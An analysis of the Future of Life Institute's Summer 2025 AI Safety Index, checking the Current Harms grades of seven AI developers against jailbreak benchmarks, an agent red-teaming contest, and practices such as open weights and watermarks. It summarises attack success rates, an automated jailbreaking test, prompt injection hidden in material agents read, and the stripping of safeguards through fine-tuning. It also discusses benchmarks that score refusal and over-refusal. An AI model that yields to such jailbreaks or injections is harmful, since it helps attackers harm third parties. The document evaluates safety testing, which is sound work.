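# FLI AI Safety Index, Summer 2025: the Current Harms grades of seven AI developers

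## How the Current Harms grades were made, and what they were

The AI Safety Index is the Future of Life Institute's recurring report card on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially from AI. FLI gathers evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts gives letter grades. The first edition came out in December 2024, according to FLI's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The second, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), followed on 17 July 2025.

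The second edition covers seven developers: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama), xAI (Grok) and two Chinese firms, Zhipu AI (GLM) and DeepSeek. FLI chose them for the performance of their flagship models. It left out companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build very advanced AI but had not yet released a frontier model.

Each company received a grade in six domains:

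- Risk Assessment: how well the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities.
- Current Harms: how well its released models limit present-day harms.
- Safety Frameworks: the quality of its published rules for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety: its plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability: its legal structure, lobbying and treatment of whistleblowers.
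- Information Sharing: how openly it reports on its models, risks and incidents.

The lists in the full report add up to 33 indicators, or items of evidence, across all domains, though a two-page summary, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives the number as 34. Of the eight indicators in Current Harms, five are results from outside tests of the models and three are company practices on fine-tuning, watermarks and user data.

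FLI grades AI companies and also campaigns for them to be regulated. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest experiments for six months. Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* argues that AI companies should face safety standards like those for airlines and drug makers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft US law published in December 2026, would require independent tests before deployment. Poor grades support the case for such rules, and when the 2025 edition appeared, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, took the results as proof that self-regulation was not working.

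The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gets most of its money from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin. FLI's *Finances* page rules out donations from AI companies, but it also records that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the seven graded, funded FLI's first AI safety grant programme about a decade before the index.

### Basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. For example, someone might put a request for a dangerous recipe inside a fictional story. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful prompts, for which an attack succeeded. A lower rate is safer.

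A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can filter what users send and what the model returns, and can cut off a customer who misuses it. Releasing them as open weights gives up that control, because anyone can then download, run and change the model. It also lets users run the model on their own machines and keep their data to themselves.

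Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their work, but it can also remove the model's safeguards. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can keep other protections in place while the customised model runs. It can't do this with open weights, which is why the Index discusses fine-tuning and open weights together.

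A watermark is a detectable mark in AI-generated text or images that shows where they came from. An AI system can watermark text by favouring some words over others in a pattern that a detector can find but readers do not notice.

### From evidence to grades

FLI collected its evidence between 24 March and 24 June 2025. Most of it was public: research papers, company policies, news reports, benchmark results and model cards, in which developers describe their own models. On 28 May FLI also sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, with answers due by 17 June. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. The missing replies probably mattered little for Current Harms, because the survey dealt with whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, and FLI cited no survey answers in its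 evidence for Current Harms.

FLI arranged the material in a set of grading sheets for each domain. For every indicator, the sheets gave a definition, a reason for including it and a table of facts about each company, with links to the sources. Reviewers received the sheets on 24 June, the day FLI finished collecting evidence, and had until 9 July to grade. FLI published the index on 17 July. It notes that the scores do not reflect some events of that summer, including xAI's release of Grok 4, so reviewers graded xAI with Grok 3 as its flagship model.

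Six people sat on the panel, all of them volunteers:

- Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT;
- David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal;
- Tegan Maharaj, who studies responsible AI development at HEC Montréal;
- Jessica Newman, founding director of the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley;
- Sneha Revanur, founder and president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation;
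- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. However, Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), a grant notice from that February, records $250,000 in general support for Revanur's organisation. The grant links a reviewer's employer to the publisher of the Index, not to any company under review, so it gives no obvious reason to favour one developer over another. It does make the panel somewhat less independent of FLI than the word "independent" suggests.

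FLI assigned each reviewer only the domains that matched their expertise. For each domain, the reviewer gave every company a single letter grade, from A+ to F. Reviewers did not grade individual indicators, and the indicators had no fixed weights. The instructions therefore allowed one reviewer to base a grade on jailbreak tests while another gave more weight to privacy. FLI lists this flexibility as a limitation of the method because it could make grades inconsistent.

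The reviewers all used the same written scale. It sets absolute standards, so in principle all seven companies could have earned an A, or an F. In Current Harms, an A means "Exceptional safety" with "trivial issues only", a B means "Strong safety" with "rare moderate issues", a C means "Adequate safety", a D means "Inadequate safety" with "frequent issues", and an F means "Dangerous systems". The scale describes only these five letters, but reviewers could choose among 13 grades, counting pluses and minuses, so they had to judge for themselves what separates, for example, a B from a B-.

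FLI then turned the letters into numbers on the US grade-point scale:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

A company's score in a domain is the average of its reviewers' numbers. FLI publishes that average and keeps the individual grades confidential.

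### The grades

| Company | Current Harms grade | Score | Points short of the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | B | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Anthropic | B- | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| xAI | D+ | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Zhipu AI | D | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Anthropic came first in all six domains except Current Harms. The largest gap between consecutive companies in the Current Harms ranking is 0.85 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. It separates three companies graded C+ or better from four graded D+ or worse.

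The full report of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek two different grades for Current Harms. The summary table, which appears twice, lists a D, but the domain's own table lists a D- beside the score of 0.85. The web edition also lists a D-. The D- is correct, because a D starts at 1.0 and Meta's score of 0.85 in Governance & Accountability is graded D- in every version.

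### The arithmetic behind the letters

FLI calls the grade-point values "grade boundaries". The published scores and letters show that it rounds down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Meta's 1.65 is a D+ (1.3), although it is much closer to a C- (1.7). OpenAI's 0.67 in Existential Safety is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. The July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses the same rule, grading 2.66 as a C+ and 0.65 as an F. The scores are therefore a better guide than the letters for close comparisons. Meta and xAI both have a D+ although their scores differ by 0.15, while Meta missed a C- by only 0.05.

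The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. DeepSeek's is (0 + 0.85 + 0 + 0 + 1.35 + 0) / 6 = 0.37, so all its points came from Current Harms and Governance & Accountability. The same calculation reproduces the other six overall scores from the domain scores below. The bottom row, which is not in FLI's report, averages each column.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall |
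|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.15 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.64 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.10 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.76 (C-) |
| xAI | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 1.85 | 2.3 | 1.23 (D) |
| Meta | 1.0 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.06 (D) |
| Zhipu AI | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 0.62 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.37 (F) |
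| Mean | 1.12 | 1.90 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.40 |

### How many reviewers graded Current Harms?

FLI does not give the number of reviewers for each domain. DeepSeek's score of 0.85 and Meta's 1.65 suggest that an even number (two, four or six) graded Current Harms, assuming that each reviewer graded every company. Every letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so three or five grades cannot average 0.85 or 1.65.

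The Current Harms scores seem most likely to be averages of two reviewers' grades. All seven are multiples of 0.05, as the average of two grades always is. An average of four grades would be such a multiple only about half the time, and an average of six about a third of the time, so seven out of seven would be unlikely. This inference is rough because reviewers don't pick grades at random. In Existential Safety, scores such as 0.33 and 0.67 fit three or six graders.

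If one grader had marked Meta a single step higher, its letter would have risen to a C-, whether there were two, four or six graders. The smallest step on the scale, for example from a D to a D+, is worth 0.3, so Meta's score would have been at least 1.80 with two graders, 1.725 with four and 1.70 with six, which is just enough for a C-. With two graders, a step of 0.3 would have raised Meta's overall score only from 1.06 to 1.08.

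If there were only two graders, the order at the top is also fragile. Only a B+ with a C+, or an A+ with a D+, would average to Anthropic's 2.8. Either way, the two reviewers were at least three steps apart on Anthropic, and if the harsher one had graded it one step higher, it would have tied with OpenAI at 3.0. DeepSeek's 0.85 could reflect close agreement, with a D and a D-, or a wider split, with a C- and an F. The individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside FLI and the panel can tell which.

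### Current Harms beside the other domains

The panel graded the companies' plans for future AI much more harshly than the models already in use. The mean score was 1.9 in Current Harms, just under a C, and 0.43 in Existential Safety. The best score in Existential Safety, Anthropic's 1.0, would have tied for sixth in Current Harms. All seven companies scored higher in Current Harms than overall, so the domain raised every company's final score.

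The two means are not strictly comparable. The written standards differ from domain to domain. An A in Risk Assessment, for example, reflects confidence that a company would detect dangerous capabilities in time, not how its models behave. The graders may also have differed. But the gap is too wide for one or two strict reviewers to explain, since five of the seven companies received an F in Existential Safety and none did in Current Harms.

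## Checking the grades against the evidence

The Current Harms grades draw on five outside tests, three of them safety benchmarks and two of them tests of resistance to attack. The results put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of the other five companies. They are a weaker basis for ranking those five against each other, because some results are missing, some come from old models, and two seem to be labeled with the wrong model's name.

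The table gives the main evidence that FLI put in the grading sheets. A dash means that FLI had no data.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Zhipu AI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, average | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | – | 0.87 |
| HarmBench (part of HELM Safety) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.45 | – | 0.47 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.51 | – | 0.53 |
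| TrustLLM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Agent challenge, attack success | 1.45% | 2.46% | – | 5.90% | 4.14% | – | – |
| Cisco test, attack success | 36% | 86% (GPT-4o), 26% (o1-preview) | 64% | 96% | – | – | 100% |
| Flagship model's weights | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Watermarks | None found | Images (removable label) | Text and images | Images | None found | None found | None found |
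| Trains on users' chats by default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Higher scores are safer in the first four rows. Lower rates are safer in the two rows on attacks.

### Safety benchmarks

HELM Safety is a test suite from Stanford University. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five existing tests:

- HarmBench: 321 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks someone into clicking a link.
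- SimpleSafetyTests: 100 short requests that are obviously dangerous.
- BBQ: 58,492 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.
- AnthropicRedTeam: 38,961 attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model.
- XSTest: 450 prompts that check whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound similar.

The averages run from 0.86 for xAI's Grok 3 Beta to 0.98 for OpenAI's o3. Almost all of that difference comes from HarmBench, where scores run from 0.45 to 0.98. On each of the other four tests, the best and worst models are at most 0.05 apart. Without HarmBench, all six averages would fall between 0.96 and 0.98. Two Stanford AIMS entries in a catalogue of AI tests, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*, mark those tests as saturated, meaning most models now score too high for the tests to separate them.

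FLI describes HarmBench as a test of jailbreak resistance, but Kaiyom and colleagues reported scores for jailbroken versions of the requests separately, and models did about 26% worse on those. The HarmBench scores in FLI's table therefore seem to measure how models handle plain harmful requests. If so, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek R1 often helped with undisguised harmful requests. High scores are less informative. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that their tests cannot show that a model is safe, because they cover only some risks, and none of them deeply.

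The companies' scores are further apart on AIR-Bench, but in nearly the same order. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws 314 categories of risk from eight sets of government rules and 16 company policies, and covers them with 5,694 prompts. One prompt contains a customer's financial details and an instruction to decide whether the customer gets a loan. A model's score is the share of prompts it refuses, which ranges from 0.51 for Grok 3 Beta to 0.85 for o3.

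A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, and Zeng and colleagues accept that this may not be ideal. But all the models did well on XSTest, which penalises refusing too much, so there is little sign that the leaders scored well that way. Another possible problem is that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers in both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, and OpenAI came first in both. On AIR-Bench, at least, GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with those of human graders.

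TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, and the seven companies' total scores are close, between 0.60 and 0.64. OpenAI's o3, which leads the other two benchmarks, ties for fifth here, mainly because it scored only 0.43 for truthfulness. Scores on the safety component also differ by at most 0.05, so a reviewer could reasonably have ignored this indicator.

### Resistance to attack

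The agent challenge tested models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The security company Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal other patients' records.

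Participants eventually broke every model on every task, so the attack success rate indicates only how much effort it takes to break a model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.45%, or about one success in 69 attempts. FLI gives Meta a rate of 5.90%, or about one in 17.

FLI attributes that 5.90% to Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's 4.14% to Grok 3 Beta, but neither name appears on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, the source FLI cites. The leaderboard lists Llama 3.1 405B at 5.88% and Grok 2 at 4.13%. FLI seems to have attributed older models' results to Meta's and xAI's flagship models. The small differences probably arose because the leaderboard kept updating after the contest. When Gray Swan (2025) published the contest results on 9 May, the two rates were 5.89% and 4.15%. Seven models appear only under code names, at their developers' request, but none has a rate near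 5.90%.

Google DeepMind's models also took part, but its flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not, and the leaderboard names no Google model. The flagship's absence probably helped Google, whose C+ might have been lower if reviewers had had a result for that model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later contest in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of 13 models, at 8.5%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. That contest covered only attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so its rates are not comparable with those in FLI's table.

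The technology company Cisco ran the other attack test with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and published the results in January 2025. They ran an automated jailbreaking program on six models for less than $50 in total, using 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench. The program succeeded on all 50 with DeepSeek R1 and, by FLI's figures, on 48 with Llama 3.1 405B.

Fifty requests are too few for close comparisons. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 13 (26%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 18 (36%), with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 16–40% and 24–50%. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the interval for the 10-point difference runs from −8 to +28 points, so the test does not show which model was safer. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B differ by only two requests, which is even weaker evidence of a real difference. But the gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large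 to be chance.

There are two other reasons to give Cisco's test limited weight:

- Most of the models were old. By the time of grading, every company in the test except DeepSeek had a newer flagship. For OpenAI, reviewers had to choose between two old models, one of which did best of the six and the other third worst.
- It overlaps with HELM Safety. HarmBench supplied Cisco's requests and also most of the differences in HELM Safety, so a company whose model did badly on that dataset could lose credit twice.

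Cisco has since run larger tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) used 2,006 single prompts per model, which cut the margin of error to at most about three points. Rankings changed when attackers could keep trying over several turns, and the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 73%. HarmBench and TrustLLM use only single prompts, so they miss this kind of weakness.

### Company practices and the open-weights trade-off

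The indicator on fine-tuning covers whether customers can train away a model's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let customers fine-tune some models on hosted services, where other protections stay in place. xAI did not release Grok 3's weights. Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek released the weights of their flagship models without safeguards designed to survive further training. FLI reports that the panel criticised all three for this.

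Google DeepMind led on watermarks with SynthID, which marks both text and images, although few people had access to its detector. Meta put invisible watermarks in images but did not release its detector to the public. OpenAI labelled images in their metadata, which is stored alongside the picture and is trivial to remove. It had also developed a text watermark but not released it. FLI found no watermarks at Anthropic, xAI, Zhipu or DeepSeek. Their absence matters less at Anthropic than at the others because Claude does not generate images.

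The privacy indicator covers whether a company trains on users' conversations by default and whether users can run its flagship model on their own computers. At the time, only Anthropic did not train on conversations by default, though it made an exception for those flagged as breaking its rules. Google and OpenAI exempted business customers. Only Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek let users run their flagship models on their own computers, which the panel acknowledged allows the highest level of privacy.

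These three companies therefore lost credit for open weights under one indicator and gained it under another. This is consistent because private hosting protects a model's users, while safeguards protect anyone those users might harm. Each reviewer had to decide which mattered more. I think harm to others deserves more weight in a domain about harm, especially since few people can run such large models themselves. People who use DeepSeek's own chatbot get no privacy benefit from the open weights.

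These practices may explain the wide gap between Google DeepMind's score and Meta's. The benchmark results are too close to explain it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both average 0.91 on HELM Safety and are only 0.05 apart on AIR-Bench. Google's clearest advantages are its closed weights, SynthID and a better result in Cisco's test of older models.

### DeepSeek: repeated poor results

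DeepSeek's low grade has solid support. R1 had the second-lowest score of six models on both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, and the worst result in Cisco's test. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, trained on users' chats and had no watermark that FLI could find. The weakness persisted in later models. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time.

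The evidence does not clearly show that DeepSeek was worse than xAI. xAI got the better grade, but Grok 3 Beta did slightly worse than R1 on all three benchmarks. In xAI's favour, it kept its flagship model's weights closed and had a middling result in the agent challenge, probably with Grok 2. The panel singled out DeepSeek for its failures in adversarial tests, but xAI may have avoided the same criticism only because Cisco did not test its models. Grok 3 Beta had the lowest HarmBench score of all, so it might have done badly in Cisco's test too.

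### Zhipu AI: a D with almost no test results

Zhipu received a D, even though its GLM-4 model tied with Claude 4 Opus for first place on TrustLLM, the only one of the five outside tests that had results for Zhipu.

GLM-4's TrustLLM result is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on fairness, where GLM-4 scored 0.61 and the other models scored between 0.38 and 0.45. Without fairness, it would rank fifth of seven. It came last on privacy and ethics but third on safety, behind Claude and o3. These scores don't suggest that GLM-4 is unusually dangerous.

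The case for a D has to rest mainly on company practices. Zhipu released its flagship's weights without durable safeguards, and FLI found no watermarks. The grading sheet lists Zhipu as training on users' chats but cites no source for this, though it cites one for each of the other six companies. DeepSeek had the same record on all three practices. A reviewer who cared most about open weights could have given both companies a D.

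The written standard for a D is "frequent issues" and poorly controlled serious harms, but reviewers had almost no evidence of how often GLM-4 caused such problems. The scale had no option for missing evidence. Some reviewers may have treated the lack of results as a bad sign, or assumed that Zhipu's model resembled DeepSeek's. Neither is a good reason, because Stanford, Cisco and Gray Swan chose which models to test.

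Later evidence suggests the grade may have been about right anyway. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), from that November, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.55, above DeepSeek R1 (0.48) and xAI's Grok 4 (0.40) but below the other five models, which all scored above 0.70. This is only weak support, because GLM-4.5-Air is not the model reviewers graded. Zhipu still had no HELM Safety result in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). For July 2025, "not enough evidence" would have been a more accurate verdict than a D.

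### Which of FLI's stated limitations apply

FLI lists several limitations of the index as a whole. They affect Current Harms unevenly:

- Reliance on disclosure. FLI cannot verify companies' statements, and it may mistake secrecy for poor practice. This matters less here than in other domains, because outsiders produced five of the eight indicators. It does affect watermarks and privacy. "None found" does not prove that a company has no watermark.
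- A Western-centric method. FLI says that its emphasis on self-governance and information-sharing may disadvantage Zhipu and DeepSeek. That is a weak excuse for poor results in safety tests, and AIR-Bench draws on Chinese rules as well as American and European ones. The problem for Zhipu is that Western testers had mostly overlooked its models.
- Language barriers. FLI may have missed documents in Chinese, which could affect what it found on watermarks and privacy at both Chinese companies.
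- Limited coverage. The indicators include only practices for which FLI could find useful evidence. In this domain they say little about how often people actually suffer harm from the models.
- Reviewers' judgment. Besides the free weighting of indicators, FLI names the influence of reviewers' backgrounds. Both matter a great deal here, since open weights count in both directions and the test results have so many gaps.

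FLI's list omits old models, overlapping tests and sampling error, which are serious problems for this domain. It also omits a gap in the evidence on the Chinese companies. Elsewhere in the grading sheets, FLI notes that public generative AI services in China must pass a government-supervised security assessment. The Current Harms sheets contain no results from those assessments, so reviewers could not tell how well Zhipu's or DeepSeek's services had done.

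## Comparing the 2025 grades with those of 2024

Between December 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI's Current Harms grade rose from a D+ to a B and Zhipu's fell from a D+ to a D. The evidence partly supports the conclusion that OpenAI's models became much safer, but gives little support to the conclusion that Zhipu's became less safe. Between the two editions, FLI changed its tests, written standard, panel and company survey, and the companies released new models.

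The first edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), graded six companies. DeepSeek joined in 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | D+ (1.68) | B (3.0) | +1.32 |
| Anthropic | B- (2.83) | B- (2.8) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.50) | C+ (2.5) | 0 |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ (1.65) | +0.47 |
| xAI | D (1.00) | D+ (1.5) | +0.50 |
| Zhipu AI | D+ (1.50) | D (1.0) | −0.50 |
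| DeepSeek | – | D- (0.85) | – |

The mean score of the six original companies rose from 1.78 to 2.08. OpenAI accounts for three-quarters of that rise, and the mean of the other five rose only from 1.80 to 1.89. In its summary of the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported "modest progress by some companies in certain domains".

### Different indicators

The domain had nine indicators in 2024 and eight in 2025. Only five were in both editions.

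- Dropped: the SEAL leaderboard, on which the company Scale AI counted how often models broke safety rules under attack; Gray Swan's Jailbreaking Arena, where people tried to jailbreak chatbots; carbon offsets; and data crawling, which covered whether companies respect websites' requests not to be copied.
- Added: HELM Safety, the agent challenge and Cisco's jailbreak test.
- Kept: AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, fine-tuning protections, watermarks and user privacy. The privacy indicator now also covered whether users could run the flagship model privately, which FLI had mentioned in 2024 only in a remark about Meta.

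Outside tests made up four of nine indicators in 2024 and five of eight in 2025. The list changed again in December 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) used seven indicators.

Gray Swan ran an attack test for each edition, but the results are not comparable because the first tested chatbots and the second tested agents. In the 2024 arena, 1.94% of requests succeeded against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. FLI lists 5.90% for Meta in 2025, under the name Llama 4 Maverick, but this threefold increase does not show a deterioration.

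### Different models

AIR-Bench and TrustLLM are the only tests common to both years. These are the scores in the two sets of grading sheets:

| Company | AIR-Bench 2024 | AIR-Bench 2025 | TrustLLM 2024 | TrustLLM 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.63 (GPT-4o) | 0.85 (o3) | 0.72 (o1-preview) | 0.61 (o3) |
| Anthropic | 0.93 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.82 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.76 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.64 (Claude 4 Opus) |
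| Google DeepMind | 0.82 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.74 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.62 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta | 0.59 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.69 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.73 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.60 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| xAI | – | 0.51 (Grok 3 Beta) | 0.72 (Grok 2) | 0.61 (Grok 3 Beta) |
| Zhipu AI | – | – | 0.70 (GLM-4 Plus) | 0.64 (GLM-4 32B) |

AIR-Bench is the better of the two benchmarks for comparing years because it used the same prompts and risk categories in both editions. On TrustLLM, all six companies' scores fell by between 0.06 and 0.13, and every company lost more than 0.2 on the privacy component. It is unlikely that all six developers' models became so much worse at protecting privacy within months. A change in the test or its scoring is more plausible, so only the companies' relative positions on TrustLLM are worth comparing.

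### A different standard

FLI also rewrote the descriptions of the grades:

| Grade | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No meaningful risk to the public; potentially harmful capabilities held back until safety is guaranteed | Exceptional safety; trivial issues only; no potential for serious harm |
| B | Highly responsible products and practices that effectively protect the public | Strong safety; rare moderate issues; serious harms well controlled |
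| C | Considerable efforts; moderate protection | Adequate safety; some moderate issues; serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Minimal efforts; insufficient protection | Inadequate safety; frequent issues; serious harms poorly controlled |
| F | Outright harmful products; no effective mitigations | Dangerous systems; pervasive issues; serious harms uncontrolled |

The 2024 scale rewarded effort and responsible development as well as results, so carbon offsets could count. The 2025 scale covers only how often problems occur and how serious they are. This favours a company with good test scores, such as OpenAI, over one that relies on its stated practices, as Zhipu did in 2024. But three of the eight indicators in 2025 were still company practices, and it is not obvious how a reviewer would translate a practice such as training on users' chats into a rating such as "frequent issues".

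The instructions to reviewers also differed on company size. In 2024 FLI told reviewers that industry leaders and larger companies should meet a higher standard. It also said it would add a small bonus to the scores of xAI and Zhipu, but cancelled the bonus after grading. In 2025 it asked reviewers to apply the same standard to every company, whatever its size or location.

### A different panel and a shorter survey

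The 2024 panel had seven members, according to the Future of Life Institute, and five of them returned in 2025: Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur and Russell. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, left because he lacked time, and Hadfield-Menell replaced him. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, did not take part in 2025 because of a family emergency.

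The number of people who graded Current Harms probably changed more than the panel's membership did. In 2024 FLI chose a subset of the panel for this domain, and at least four reviewers graded each domain. The 2024 scores are consistent with either four or six graders. If only two people graded the domain in 2025, as seems likely from the scores, at least two of the 2024 graders did not grade it again. FLI has not said who graded it in either year.

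With two graders, a company's score moves by 0.5 if one of them marks it a full letter higher or lower. The changes for Meta, xAI and Zhipu are all about that size, so a difference of opinion between graders could explain any of them. OpenAI's rise of 1.32 is too large to explain this way, because both graders would have had to mark it more than a full letter above the 2024 average, or one of them more than two and a half letters above.

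FLI also cut its company survey from 85 questions to 34. It dropped the 2024 section on current harms, which covered watermarks, training on users' chats, copyright, carbon emissions, data crawling and deepfakes. Zhipu lost the most from this change. It made little difference for most companies, because only xAI and Zhipu had filled in the 2024 survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had sent links to public documents, and OpenAI had declined to take part.

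### OpenAI's rise

FLI named o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship in 2024, but only one of that year's four outside tests, TrustLLM, covered it. The other three used GPT-4o, an older model. The comparison behind OpenAI's rise in grade is therefore mostly between GPT-4o and o3.

GPT-4o did badly. It had 67 violations on SEAL, while the other three models tested had 8 to 16. It also had the highest jailbreak rate in Gray Swan's arena, 4.15%, and came third of four on AIR-Bench. The 2024 panel singled out OpenAI's models as particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

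OpenAI's newer model refused 85% of the harmful requests in AIR-Bench, up from 63% for the older one, which put the company first. The refusal rate rose in all four of the benchmark's broad areas, most for societal risks such as surveillance, where it went from 55% to 94%. Changes in the test can't easily explain the increase, since Anthropic's and Google's scores on the same prompts went down.

The other four shared indicators show little or no improvement:

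- TrustLLM: OpenAI came fourth of six in 2024. Among the same six companies in 2025, it tied for fourth.
- Watermarks: in both years, OpenAI marked images only with a label that users could easily remove.
- Privacy: in both years, it trained on consumers' chats by default but not on those of business customers.
- Fine-tuning: in both years, it offered this only as a hosted service.

The new tests helped OpenAI further. o3 came first on HELM Safety and had the second-lowest attack rate of the four companies listed for the agent challenge. The index also no longer included the two attack tests on which GPT-4o had come last. o3 might have done well on those too, but FLI had no results to show this.

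Reviewers graded the domain as a whole, so the 1.32-point rise cannot be divided exactly, but Google's 2024 grade allows a rough estimate of how much of it came from OpenAI's newer model. Google received 2.50 that year with an AIR-Bench score of 0.82, close to o3's 0.85, and it also trained on users' chats. By that comparison, the shared indicators could have raised OpenAI's grade from 1.68 to about 2.5 under the 2024 standard. This estimate is probably too high, because Google also had better watermarks and the best results in both attack tests. At least half a point of the rise therefore seems to come from the new tests, the new standard or the graders.

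Part of the apparent improvement may also have come before the first edition. In Cisco's test, jailbreaks worked far less often on o1-preview than on GPT-4o. FLI's 2024 evidence relied on GPT-4o, so it probably understated how well OpenAI's flagship resisted attack at the time.

The 2025 grade has the opposite problem, because every result for OpenAI except Cisco's came from o3, while customers could still use and fine-tune GPT-4o. The B is good evidence that OpenAI's best model had become safer, but weaker evidence about everything else the company offered. The 2025 panel also described the progress more modestly than the jump in the grade suggests, crediting Anthropic and OpenAI with "incremental improvements in model robustness".

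### Zhipu's fall

In 2024 Zhipu told FLI that it watermarked all AI output and had five researchers working on better methods. It also said its chatbot's default settings did not allow training on users' input. The panel credited both answers and named Zhipu and Anthropic as the only companies that did not train on users' chats by default. But the panel noted that Zhipu did not seem to document its watermarks on its website.

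The 2025 sheets list "None found" for Zhipu's watermarks and "Yes" for training on chats. Zhipu answered FLI's survey again that year, but FLI did not ask about either practice. The closest questions were about records of outside testers' sessions and of employees' use of the models. Zhipu could have raised watermarks or user data in a comment box at the end, but left it empty.

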